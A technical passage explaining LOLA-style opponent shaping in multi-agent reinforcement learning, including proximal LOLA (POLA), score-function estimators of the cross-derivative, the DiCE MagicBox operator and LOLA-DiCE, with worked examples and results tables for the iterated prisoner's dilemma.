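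The effect appears with two coin-tossing agents and the LOLA payoffs. With the usual sigmoid parameters, a naive learner's slopes are −1.5 after each outcome and −0.25 for the opening move, so it lowers cooperation everywhere. After the change, the slopes are +8 after the opponent exploits it, −17.5 after the other three outcomes, and −16.25 for the opening move, so the agent learns to cooperate only after its opponent has exploited it.

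LOLA ended up with this pattern too. Zhao and colleagues used a game in which each cooperator pays 1 into a pot, which is then multiplied by a cooperation factor and split equally. A factor of 1.33 is equivalent to the original LOLA payoffs, apart from a change of scale and a constant. These are the average cooperation probabilities over 20 runs and both agents:

| Rule and policy | Start | Both cooperated | Only the opponent cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
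|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, tabular | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, tabular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, changed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

LOLA learned tit-for-tat perfectly with a tabular policy, which has one parameter per situation. With a neural network, LOLA often defected, even though the game was the same and the gradients were also exact. The researchers tuned the learning rates for every version, so a single badly chosen step size doesn't explain the failure.

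Cooperation was easier to learn when it was more valuable. At a factor of 1.6, neural-network LOLA cooperated 97% or 98% of the time after its opponent cooperated. At 1.1, it cooperated at most 3% of the time in any situation.

The problem can arise even between two networks of the same design. Zhao and colleagues gave two such networks different weights but identical policies, and after one LOLA update the policies were clearly different.

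This also makes LOLA ambiguous when an agent has to infer its opponent's policy from the opponent's moves, because the agent can learn how the opponent behaves but not which parameters produce that behaviour. In a test that kept each agent's own policy tabular and varied only its model of the opponent, LOLA agents still learned reciprocity with a neural-network model. With a linearly transformed model they mostly defected, cooperating only 23% of the time even after mutual cooperation.

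The belief-based method of Sane and colleagues avoids this ambiguity only if the opponent's behaviour depends on beliefs that it updates by the assumed rule.

### LOLA as an approximate proximal update

Proximal LOLA (POLA), the repair that Zhao and colleagues propose, starts from another way to write a gradient step. A proximal update maximises a function f while penalising distance from the current parameters:

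$$\theta'=\arg\max_{\phi}\Big[f(\phi)-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2\Big].$$

Now replace f with its straight-line approximation at θ, which is f(θ) + ∇f(θ)ᵀ(φ − θ). The derivative of the bracket with respect to φ is ∇f(θ) − (φ − θ)/λ. Setting it to zero gives

$$\theta'=\theta+\lambda\nabla f(\theta),$$

an ordinary gradient step of size λ.

LOLA contains two such steps, one inside the other. For the inner step, hold agent 1's policy fixed, approximate V² by a straight line in agent 2's parameters, and set λ = η. The result is the familiar naive step, θ² + η∇₂V². For the outer step, let f(φ) be agent 1's return when it uses parameters φ and agent 2 has responded to them with that naive step. Approximating f by a straight line and setting λ = δ gives

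$$\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1\Big[V^1\big(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\eta\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big)\Big],$$

which is LOLA with direct differentiation.

The derivation also identifies the source of the trouble. The penalty measures distance between lists of parameters, and that distance changes when the parameters change, even if the behaviour doesn't. POLA instead penalises a measure D of the difference between policies, and it uses the full returns instead of straight-line approximations:

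$$\begin{aligned}
\theta^{1\prime}&=\arg\max_{\phi}\Big[V^1\big(\phi,\theta^{2\prime}(\phi)\big)-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi})\Big],\\
\theta^{2\prime}(\phi)&=\arg\max_{\psi}\Big[V^2(\phi,\psi)-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\psi})\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here π is the policy that a set of parameters produces, and the two β values control how far each policy may move. Agent 1 looks for a policy that will do well after agent 2 responds with its own limited improvement.

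Every term in these formulas depends only on the policies, so two agents that start with the same policy but different parameters solve the same problem and arrive at the same new policy. Zhao and colleagues prove this assuming that each maximisation has a unique solution.

Solving both problems exactly is usually impractical. For the memory-one IPD, the researchers used a simpler version called outer POLA, which keeps the naive gradient step for agent 2. Agent 1 takes repeated gradient steps on its penalised objective, recomputing agent 2's response each time, until its policy stops changing. As the measure of difference they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged equally over the five situations. If an agent's cooperation probability in one situation changes from p to q, the divergence there is

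$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With the same cooperation factor of 1.33, outer POLA learned reciprocity in all three versions:

| Outer POLA's policy | Start | Both cooperated | Only the opponent cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Changed parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

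The improvement is large, but these policies are less strict than tabular LOLA's tit-for-tat. After cooperating, the average neural-network agent cooperates again 99% of the time if its opponent also cooperated and 45% of the time if its opponent defected. The difference of 0.54 is barely above the reciprocity of about 0.52 needed to make cooperation worthwhile with these payoffs.

Outer POLA also depends partly on how the policies are parameterized, because agent 2's simulated step is an ordinary gradient step. At a factor of 1.1, where cooperation is worth little, the version with a changed parameterization cooperated in only 60% of opening moves. A further approximation, POLA-DiCE, extends the method to sampled play.

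POLA doesn't make the agents' forecasts of each other consistent. Zhao and colleagues note that COLA and SOS still depend on how the policies are parameterized, and they leave combining these methods with POLA to future work.

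## How is the second-order term estimated from sampled play?

Exact LOLA needs a formula for each agent's return, and few games have one. In the Coin Game, a small grid world in which Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA, the policies are neural networks and the return has no closed form. The agents have only rollouts, a large batch of episodes played before each update with both policies fixed. From these, agent 1 has to estimate the gradients of its return with respect to its own parameters, ∇₁V¹, and agent 2's, ∇₂V¹, as well as the cross-derivative ∇₁₂V² of agent 2's return.

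### The score function

Averaging the recorded returns gives an estimate of V¹ but not of its slope. The recorded rewards are fixed numbers, and θ¹ affects only how often each outcome occurs.

Let x be a random outcome with probability p(x; θ) and payoff f(x). Multiplying and dividing by p turns the derivative of the expected payoff back into an average over outcomes, which sampling can estimate:

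$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[f(x)]=\sum_x f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p(x;\theta)=\sum_x p(x;\theta)\,f(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p(x;\theta)}{p(x;\theta)}=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x;\theta)\big].$$

The score function is the gradient of the log-probability. For an agent that cooperates with probability q, the score is 1/q when it cooperates and −1/(1 − q) when it defects. At q = 1/2, these values are +2 and −2. The score's average is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

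The probability of a whole episode τ is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and both agents' action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ¹ leaves only agent 1's own actions. Number the rounds from 0 to T, and write $z^i_l=\nabla_i\log\pi^i(u^i_l\mid s_l)$ for the score of agent i's action $u^i_l$ in situation $s_l$. With $R^1$ for agent 1's discounted total reward in the episode,

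$$\nabla_1V^1=\mathbb E\Big[R^1\sum_{l=0}^{T}z^1_l\Big],\qquad \nabla_2V^1=\mathbb E\Big[R^1\sum_{l=0}^{T}z^2_l\Big].$$

The environment's probabilities have dropped out, so agent 1 doesn't need a model of how the game works. It does need agent 2's policy to compute the scores $z^2_l$. Foerster and colleagues first assume that agent 1 knows agent 2's parameters. When it doesn't, they estimate the parameters from agent 2's observed actions by maximum likelihood. The formulas are exact for episodes of fixed length and approximate for an endless game, but the error is small. With γ = 0.96, the rounds after the 150th carry about 0.2% of the total discount weight.

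### Applying it twice

Agent 2's own gradient is the average of $R^2\sum_l z^2_l$. Differentiating that recorded quantity with respect to θ¹ gives zero, because the rewards are fixed numbers and agent 2's scores depend only on θ². Agent 1's influence is again in the probability of the episode. Applying the score function a second time, with $R^2\sum_l z^2_l$ as the payoff, gives

$$\nabla_{12}V^2=\mathbb E\Big[R^2\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{T}z^1_l\Big)\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{T}z^2_l\Big)^{T}\Big].$$

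The superscript T outside the bracket means transpose. A column of length d₁ times a row of length d₂ gives the required d₁ × d₂ matrix.

This step relies on the agents sampling their actions independently. In each round, each agent draws from its own policy without seeing the other's current move, so the episode's probability splits into one factor containing θ¹ and another containing θ². If the payoff in the score-function formula depended on θ¹, the derivative would have an extra term, the average of the payoff's gradient. That term is zero here, but it would not be if agent 2 could read agent 1's policy and adjust its action probabilities directly. Agent 2 may still react to agent 1's earlier moves, since they are part of the situation $s_l$.

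The split also means the estimator never needs a policy's second derivative. It multiplies first derivatives, which any ordinary policy-gradient program already computes.

### Dropping later actions

An action cannot affect a reward that the agents have already received. The expected reward in round t depends only on play up to that round, so we can apply the formula to an episode that stops there. Adding up the rewards gives the version that Foerster and colleagues use:

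$$\nabla_{12}V^2=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\; Z^1_t\,(Z^2_t)^{T}\Big],\qquad Z^i_t=\sum_{l=0}^{t}z^i_l .$$

The longer formula has the same mean as the shorter one, but its extra terms add noise. Each extra term contains the score of at least one action taken after round t, and that score averages zero given everything that happened before it. If both scores come from the same later round, their product also averages zero because the two actions are sampled independently.

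A reward in round 10 may depend on agent 2's move in round 3 and agent 1's reply in round 4, so the formula has to include every pair of earlier actions by the two agents. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rounds, which makes the estimate noisy in long games.

### A check by hand

We can test the formula on the two-round game used earlier. Agent 2 cooperates in round 1 with probability q. In round 2, agent 1 cooperates with probability a if agent 2 cooperated and b if it defected. The cross-derivative of V² with respect to a and q is 2γ = 1.92, and the estimator's average should equal this value.

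Set a = b = q = 1/2. Agent 1's cooperation gives agent 2 two points more than its defection would, worth 2γ = 1.92 after discounting. This is the only part of agent 2's reward that matters here. The last column instead uses agent 2's entire return and all the scores, as in the longer formula:

| Agent 2's move, agent 1's reply | Probability | Product of scores | Relevant reward | Estimate | Estimate from the entire return |
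|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 1/4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.92 | 7.68 | −12.00 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1/4 | −2 × 2 = −4 | 0 | 0 | 19.68 |
| Defects, either reply | 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1.92 | 0 | 0 |

The product is zero in the last row because agent 1 uses b there, so the score of its action with respect to a is zero. The fifth column averages 7.68/4 = 1.92, the true value, and the sixth averages (−12 + 19.68)/4 = 1.92 as well.

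No single episode gives an estimate near the true value of 1.92. Reducing the standard error to 10% of that value takes 300 episodes if the estimator uses only the relevant reward, and about 3,500 if it uses the entire return. The difference arises because the entire return includes agent 2's payoff of −3 from round 1, which agent 1's later reply cannot change. This payoff contributes −12 to the estimate when agent 1 cooperates and +12 when it defects, and these contributions cancel only on average.

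The relevant reward is measured in points above the mutual-defection payoff. With the payoffs as printed, agent 2 gets 0 in round 2 if agent 1 cooperates and −2 if agent 1 defects, so the 7.68 comes from the second row instead of the first. The mean and spread stay the same.

### The complete update

Putting hats on estimated quantities, the policy-gradient version of LOLA, called LOLA-PG, changes θ¹ by

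$$\delta\,\widehat{\nabla_1V^1}\;+\;\delta\eta\;\widehat{\nabla_{12}V^2}\;\widehat{\nabla_2V^1}.$$

This is original LOLA, which omits the middle term. Every factor is a derivative at the current parameters, so the agents never have to play with agent 2's predicted next policy. Foerster and colleagues also subtract a baseline when estimating the own gradient, using a learned estimate of the return called a critic, but their formula for the cross-derivative has no baseline.

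As in the exact version, a program doesn't have to build the matrix. Let w be the estimate of ∇₂V¹. The shaping term is then η times the average over episodes of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\,\big(Z^2_t\cdot w\big)\,Z^1_t .$$

The dot product $Z^2_t\cdot w$ is positive if agent 2's actions so far are, on balance, ones that agent 1 would benefit from seeing more often. If a particular reply by agent 1 to such actions tends to be followed by higher rewards for agent 2, the update makes that reply more likely. In the two-round game, this makes agent 1 more likely to reward agent 2's cooperation, which is how the exact shaping term produced reciprocity.

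Agent 1 still needs to know agent 2's rewards. Fitting a model to agent 2's actions supplies its policy but not its payoffs.

### Multiplying two estimates

The shaping term multiplies two noisy estimates, and the average of a product is not always the product of the averages. Suppose a quantity is 3 and an estimate of it is 2 or 4 with equal probability. The product of two independent estimates averages 9, which is the correct square. Squaring a single estimate gives 4 or 16, which averages 10.

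The same thing can happen if agent 1 estimates ∇₁₂V² and ∇₂V¹ from the same episodes. Let $C_i$ and $w_i$ be the two estimates from episode i, with true values C and w. Averaging each over a batch of N episodes and multiplying gives N² pairs. In N(N − 1) of them, the two estimates come from different episodes and are independent. In the other N, they come from the same episode. The expected product is therefore

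$$\mathbb E\big[\hat C\,\hat w\big]=C\,w+\frac1N\Big(\mathbb E[C_iw_i]-C\,w\Big).$$

The second term is the bias. It is zero if the two estimates are uncorrelated within an episode, but usually they aren't, since the same actions and scores are used in both. Agent 1 can remove the bias by using separate batches, or by using one batch and leaving out the N pairs that match an episode with itself.

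The bias can be large when the batch is small. In the two-round game, the cross-derivative is 1.92 and agent 1's return has slope 2 in q, so the correct product is 3.84. With the printed payoffs and no baseline, reusing one batch of N episodes gives an expected value of 3.84 − 11.21/N. For a single episode this is −7.37, which has the wrong sign and would make agent 1 less likely to reward cooperation. With ten episodes it is 2.72. With 4,000 episodes the bias is about 0.003, while the random error in the product has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

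The bias falls in proportion to 1/N but the noise only in proportion to 1/√N, so noise is the bigger problem in large batches. Both are problems in small batches, and averaging over many updates reduces only the noise.

The LOLA paper doesn't specify whether both factors were estimated from the same episodes. It describes one batch of games between updates, which is consistent with using the same episodes for both, but the batch could also have been split in two, with one half for each factor. At that batch size, the choice probably made little difference in the matrix games.

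Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a wider class of methods that differentiate through a sampled learning step, including LOLA. They find a bias even when each estimated factor has its own samples. The bias arises when a method estimates the opponent's new parameters from play and then evaluates the return at that estimate. Even if the estimated parameters are right on average, the gradient at those parameters need not be, because the return is generally a nonlinear function of them. For a single opponent step, the expected error in the estimated parameters is at most ησ/√N, where σ measures the noise in one episode's gradient, so quadrupling the batch size N halves the bound.

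LOLA-PG avoids this second kind of bias because its Taylor expansion uses only derivatives at the current parameters. With separate batches, its estimate of the Taylor gradient is therefore unbiased for games of fixed length. The Taylor gradient can still be inaccurate at large look-ahead rates, and more samples don't correct that. DiCE avoids the Taylor error by directly differentiating the return after the opponent's step, but its estimate has the second kind of bias.

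### Results in the matrix games

Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA-PG on the two matrix games with batches of 4,000 episodes and a step size of 0.005 for the policies. They again did 50 runs with pairs of identical learners. The exact-gradient LOLA results are repeated here for comparison, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Result | Naive, sampled | LOLA-PG | LOLA, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD: tit-for-tat | 20.0% | 66.4% | 81.0% |
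| IPD: reward | −1.98 (0.00) | −1.17 (0.34) | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Matching pennies: Nash | 13.2% | 93.2% | 98.8% |
| Matching pennies: reward | 0 (0.19) | 0 (0.06) | 0 (0.02) |

Pairs of LOLA learners still mostly cooperate when every derivative is estimated from sampled play, and naive learners still defect. As with exact gradients, only the results from the iterated prisoner's dilemma are evidence for shaping.

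The sampled results also support the earlier guess that the percentages count situations instead of runs. 66.4% of 50 runs would be 33.2 runs, but 66.4% of 250 situations is exactly 166. The two matching-pennies figures, 13.2% and 93.2%, also give whole numbers out of 250 but not out of 50. Pairs that always defect would score exactly 20.0%, which is what the naive learners scored. So LOLA-PG's 66.4% doesn't mean that two thirds of its pairs learned tit-for-tat.

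With an average reward of −1.17, at most eight of the 50 pairs can have defected fully, compared with at most three for exact LOLA. If seven pairs defected fully and the other 43 averaged about −1.03, the mean and spread would roughly match the reported values, although other mixtures would too. Sampling seems to have made full defection more common without making cooperation rare.

Noise is the most likely cause of the gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The sampled runs also used a learned critic, and Foerster and colleagues report the step size of 0.005 only for those runs. A run with exact gradients and otherwise identical settings would separate these effects.

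Each policy in these games has only five parameters, and LOLA-PG used 4,000 complete games for every update. When OpenAI announced LOLA, it listed as a drawback that the method works best with large batches and full rollouts, and so needs a lot of memory and computation. For *DiCE*, Foerster and colleagues reran the original method on the IPD with batches of 64 games of 150 rounds each, and it did not learn stably.

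## How does DiCE make the opponent's step differentiable?

When the returns have a closed form, a short program can compute the LOLA update by differentiating the return after the opponent's step. But the hand-derived estimator for sampled play needs a separate formula for each derivative. DiCE (Infinitely Differentiable Monte Carlo Estimator) replaces the objective that reinforcement learning programs usually differentiate, so that nearly the same short program works on sampled games.

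### Why the usual objective gives zero

Recorded rewards are plain numbers, so a program can't differentiate their average. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave a general recipe for getting around this. The program builds an artificial objective, called a surrogate loss, whose derivative is the score-function estimate. Written for agent 2's return, it is

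$$S^2=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi^2(u^2_t\mid s_t)\;\hat R^2_t ,$$

where $\hat R^2_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that agent 2 received from round t onwards. The hat means that the program treats this sum as a constant. Differentiating S² with respect to θ² gives $\sum_t z^2_t\hat R^2_t$, an unbiased estimate of agent 2's gradient, and agent 2 takes its learning step along it.

LOLA then has to differentiate that step with respect to θ¹. As in the hand derivation, neither agent 2's scores nor the recorded rewards contain θ¹, so automatic differentiation returns zero for the shaping term no matter how many games the agents play. Adding agent 1's log-probabilities to the sum doesn't help, because each term still depends on only one agent's parameters, so the cross-derivative is still zero.

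The program still runs without an error, but it treats the opponent's step as a constant. This turns the rule into LookAhead, whose learners mostly defect in the IPD.

Schulman and colleagues pointed out that one can treat the gradient estimate as a new random quantity and differentiate its average again. Applying the surrogate-loss recipe a second time gives the correct result for LOLA's cross-derivative, but the program has to construct a new objective for the second derivative. In other cases, repeating the recipe gives wrong results.

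In *DiCE*, Foerster and colleagues demonstrate this with a single random variable. Let x be 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and let the payoff be 1 − θ if x = 1 and 1 + θ if x = 0. The expected payoff is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+(1-\theta)(1+\theta)=1+\theta-2\theta^2 ,$$

so its first derivative is 1 − 4θ and its second derivative is −4. Two rounds of surrogate losses give the correct first derivative but a second derivative of −2.

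We can find the missing −2 by hand. The parameter θ changes both how often each outcome occurs and how much it pays. The second derivative therefore contains the product of the score and the payoff's slope, and it contains this product twice, because one can differentiate the probability first and the payoff second or the other way round. The product averages

$$\theta\cdot\frac1\theta\cdot(-1)+(1-\theta)\cdot\frac{-1}{1-\theta}\cdot(+1)=-2 .$$

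The two copies add up to −4, and no other term contributes because the probabilities and payoffs are linear in θ. The surrogate loss treats the payoff as a constant wherever it multiplies a log-probability, which removes one copy.

This error can stop an optimiser from converging. Newton's method divides the first derivative by the second to decide how far to move. With the correct second derivative, it reaches the best θ, 1/4, in one step. With −2, it moves twice as far, from θ to 1/2 − θ, so if it starts at 0.4 it alternates between 0.4 and 0.1 forever.

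Payoffs in the IPD don't depend directly on the policy parameters, so this error wouldn't arise there. It does arise when the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, as is common in reinforcement learning. Third derivatives are wrong even without such a bonus, and a learner needs them to differentiate through another LOLA learner's update.

### The MagicBox operator

DiCE multiplies each reward by a factor that equals 1 but has the score as its derivative. Let W be the set of sampled actions that could have influenced the reward, and let τ be the sum of their log-probabilities. (Earlier, τ was an episode; from here on it is this sum.) Foerster and colleagues call the factor MagicBox and write it as a box:

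$$\square(W)=\exp\big(\tau-\mathrm{sg}[\tau]\big),\qquad \tau=\sum_{w\in W}\log p(w;\theta).$$

The stop-gradient sg[τ] has the same value as τ, so the exponent is 0 and the box evaluates to 1. Its derivative is not zero, because the stop-gradient affects only the subtracted copy:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\square(W)=\square(W)\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta).$$

The exponential function is its own derivative, so the box remains as a factor after differentiation. Each further derivative the program takes therefore produces the score again.

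An agent that makes one move shows the difference from a surrogate loss. It cooperates with probability q = 1/2 and gets 1 point if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so its expected payoff is q. The last two columns give averages over many samples when the program differentiates each objective directly:

| | True value | With the box | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
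| First derivative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The surrogate loss is correct only for the first derivative, while the objective with the box is correct in every row. That includes the first row, so a program can also use this objective to report the agent's average return.

The box equals the ratio p/sg[p], where p is the product of the actions' probabilities. The numerator changes with the parameters while the denominator stays at its current value, so the ratio measures how much more likely the recorded actions become after a small change in the policy. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) writes DiCE in this form. Foerster and colleagues prefer the exponential because it is numerically stable. If two agents choose every move by coin toss for 150 rounds, the probability of their 300 moves is about 10⁻⁹⁰. Single-precision arithmetic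 rounds this to zero, and the ratio becomes 0/0. The sum of the logarithms is about −208, which single precision can represent.

The ingredients existed before DiCE. Schulman and colleagues listed a surrogate loss made of such ratios, but it has a separate ratio for each action and adds them up, so its cross-derivatives are still zero. Foerster and colleagues also credit earlier TensorFlow code by Josh Dillon with the exponential trick. DiCE multiplies every reward by the combined ratio of all the actions that could have influenced it. For agent i, the objective is

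$$J^i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\square_t\,r^i_t ,$$

where $\square_t$ covers both agents' actions up to and including round t.

### Why every derivative is unbiased

Foerster and colleagues prove by induction that this objective works for derivatives of every order. Take a single reward c and the set W of actions that could have influenced it. Start with c⁰ = c and define

$$c^{\,n+1}=\nabla_\theta c^{\,n}+c^{\,n}\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta).$$

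This is the score-function formula for a payoff that may itself depend on θ, so the average of $c^{\,n+1}$ is the derivative of the average of $c^{\,n}$. By induction from $c^{\,0}$, the average of $c^{\,n}$ is the n-th derivative of the expected reward.

The program doesn't construct these quantities itself. It starts from □(W)c and differentiates. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\square(W)\,c^{\,n}\big)=\square(W)\,\nabla_\theta c^{\,n}+\square(W)\,c^{\,n}\sum_{w\in W}\nabla_\theta\log p(w;\theta)=\square(W)\,c^{\,n+1}.$$

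Each differentiation turns □(W)$c^{\,n}$ into □(W)$c^{\,n+1}$. The result after n differentiations is therefore □(W)$c^{\,n}$, which has the same value as $c^{\,n}$ because □(W) evaluates to 1. Summing over the rewards completes the proof.

The set W never changes, because differentiating adds no new actions. A surrogate loss instead multiplies each action by the rewards that follow it, and the number of terms attached to each action grows with every derivative.

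The theorem covers derivatives of an expected return at the parameters that generated the games, but not calculations that feed one estimate into another. LOLA's full update is such a calculation, so a noisy opponent step still causes the bias that Liu and colleagues analysed.

### Recovering the cross-derivative

For LOLA, the program differentiates agent 2's objective once with respect to each agent's parameters. Differentiating with respect to θ² gives

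$$\nabla_2J^2=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\;\square_t\,Z^2_t ,$$

where $Z^2_t$ is again the sum of agent 2's scores up to round t. This has the same value as an ordinary estimate of agent 2's gradient, but it still contains the box, which depends on agent 1's parameters too. Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives

$$\nabla_{12}J^2=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r^2_t\;\square_t\,Z^1_t\,(Z^2_t)^T .$$

With the box at 1, this is the estimator that Foerster and colleagues derived by hand for the original LOLA.

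In the two-round game, suppose both agents cooperate and all probabilities are 1/2. The box for round 2 is (q/sg[q]) × (a/sg[a]). Its cross-derivative is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, which is the product of scores in the earlier table. Multiplying this by the reward of 1.92 gives the same 7.68.

The box has to include agent 1's actions even though the program is computing agent 2's gradient. Leaving them out would set the cross-derivative to zero and bring back the problem with the surrogate loss. The value of agent 2's gradient would stay the same, since agent 1's scores don't appear in it.

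### LOLA-DiCE step by step

Foerster and colleagues built the learning algorithm LOLA-DiCE on this objective. In the pseudocode below, `play` samples a batch of games, and `grad_x` is the gradient with respect to x.

```
function dice_return(games, i, theta1, theta2):
    total = 0
    for each game:
        tau = 0
        for t = 0 ... T:
            tau = tau + log_prob(theta1, agent 1's action in round t)
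                      + log_prob(theta2, agent 2's action in round t)
            box = exp(tau - stop_gradient(tau))
            total = total + gamma^t * box * (agent i's reward in round t)
    return total / number of games

function lola_dice_update(theta1, theta2):
    new2 = theta2
    repeat K times:
        games = play(theta1, new2)
        new2 = new2 + eta * grad_new2(dice_return(games, 2, theta1, new2))
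    games = play(theta1, new2)
    return theta1 + delta * grad_theta1(dice_return(games, 1, theta1, new2))
```

The two-round game illustrates each stage, with a = b = q = 1/2, a look-ahead rate η of 0.3, one look-ahead step (K = 1), and enough games to make sampling noise negligible.

1. **Inner rollouts.** The agents' current policies play a batch of games.
2. **The opponent's step.** Agent 2's slope in q is −1, so the program predicts that q will fall from 0.5 to 0.2. It keeps the calculation that produced this 0.2. Differentiating that calculation shows that the predicted q rises by 0.576 per unit of a and falls by 0.576 per unit of b.
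3. **Further steps, if K is above 1.** The program samples new games against the predicted opponent and moves the prediction another step.
4. **Outer rollouts.** Agent 1's current policy plays fresh games against the predicted opponent, which cooperates with probability 0.2.
5. **The learner's update.** In these games, agent 1's direct slopes are −0.192 for a and −0.768 for b. It also gains 2 points per unit of q, so its influence on agent 2 adds 1.152 to the slope for a and subtracts 1.152 from the slope for b. The totals are +0.96 and −1.92.

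Agent 1 therefore becomes more likely to reward cooperation and less likely to reward defection. With an ordinary surrogate loss in the second stage, the slopes would have been −0.192 and −0.768, and agent 1 would have lowered both probabilities.

The predicted opponent exists only inside this calculation. Agent 2's real parameters stay where they are until agent 2 makes its own update.

For one look-ahead step, the final gradient is

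$$\Big\langle\sum_t\gamma^t r^1_tZ^1_t\Big\rangle_{\text{outer}}
+\eta\,\Big\langle\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_tZ^1_t(Z^2_t)^T\Big\rangle_{\text{inner}}
\Big\langle\sum_t\gamma^t r^1_tZ^2_t\Big\rangle_{\text{outer}} ,$$

where the angle brackets are averages over a batch. In the outer games, agent 2's scores belong to its predicted policy. The term before the plus sign comes from agent 1's own moves in the outer games. The other term follows agent 1's influence from its moves in the inner games, through the opponent's learning step, to the opponent's moves in the outer games.

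This is a sampled estimate of the direct version of LOLA. It estimates the two factors in the shaping term from different games, which avoids the bias from multiplying two estimates made from the same games. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) shows that DiCE's second derivatives suit a learner that follows its expected gradient but introduce bias when the learner follows a sampled one.

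LOLA-DiCE can look ahead any number of steps. With two, agent 1 influences the opponent's final parameters in an additional way, because changing the first step also changes where the second one starts. If θ̃² is the prediction after one step, the derivative of the prediction after two is

$$\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2(\theta^1,\tilde\theta^2)+\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\,\big[I+\eta\,\nabla_{22}V^2(\theta^1,\tilde\theta^2)\big].$$

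The new matrix ∇₂₂V² is agent 2's own Hessian. Differentiating a surrogate loss twice also estimates this matrix incorrectly, because it omits the products of agent 2's scores. DiCE includes these products without any change to the program.

LOLA-DiCE needs the information about the opponent that the original LOLA needs, plus games against a policy that the opponent hasn't adopted yet. In practice this requires a simulator, since a real opponent won't play its predicted next policy on request.

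### The connection to MAML

LOLA-DiCE has the same two-level structure as model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). MAML optimizes starting parameters to perform well after a few gradient steps on a new task. In reinforcement learning, it samples games with the starting policy, takes a learning step, samples new games with the adapted policy, and then improves the starting parameters by differentiating through that learning step.

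Liu and colleagues write MAML and LOLA as cases of one formula with an inner and an outer loop. In MAML both loops update the same parameters, while in LOLA the inner loop updates the opponent's parameters and the outer loop updates the learner's.

This difference makes a missing derivative more harmful in LOLA than in MAML. If MAML's inner step is θ′ = θ + α∇V(θ), where α is its step size, the derivative of θ′ with respect to θ is I + α∇²V. Even if a program gets the Hessian wrong, the identity matrix I still provides a useful gradient. In LOLA, the derivative of the opponent's step with respect to agent 1's parameters is η∇₁₂V². It has no identity matrix because agent 2's step doesn't start from agent 1's parameters, so shaping disappears entirely if the program omits this cross-derivative.

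The original MAML code for reinforcement learning differentiated an ordinary surrogate loss twice. Foerster and colleagues note that this omitted terms from the gradient and made it biased. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) explains that the same code is correct for supervised learning, such as classifying images, because the parameters there don't affect which data the learner sees.

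### Checking the estimates

The IPD's return has a closed form, so DiCE's estimates can be compared with the true derivatives. Foerster and colleagues fixed the agents' policies, sampled 100,000 games and differentiated the DiCE objective once and twice. The correlation with the exact values was 0.999 for the gradients and 0.97 for the Hessians.

Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so an estimator that halved every second derivative, as in the Bernoulli example, would have the same correlation. The proof rules out such an error on average, and Foerster and colleagues also plotted the true and estimated entries together and found a close match.

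The Hessian is harder to estimate. A correlation of 0.97 leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the gradients from the same number of games. These figures are also weak evidence of how accurate a single update is during learning, because Foerster and colleagues used batches of only 64 there.

### Learning the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the learning experiment, Foerster and colleagues compared naive learners, the original sampled LOLA, and LOLA-DiCE with different numbers of look-ahead steps, running each method five times. LOLA-DiCE pairs reached high joint returns with batches of 64 games, which were too small for the original LOLA.

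The original method used batches of about 4,000 games, more than 60 times the 64 in a LOLA-DiCE batch. But LOLA-DiCE needs a separate batch for each look-ahead step and another for the outer rollouts. With one look-ahead step, a learner therefore uses 128 games per update, about a thirtieth of the original number.

The hand-derived estimator is also unbiased and gives the same cross-derivative from the same games, so correct second derivatives can't explain this improvement. Unlike the hand-derived method, LOLA-DiCE includes the middle term and uses fresh games to evaluate the return after the opponent's step. It can also use a baseline, although Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) note in *Loaded DiCE* that the original DiCE baseline doesn't reduce the noise in higher derivatives. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It also measured success by joint return,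 which doesn't show whether the agents learned to reciprocate.

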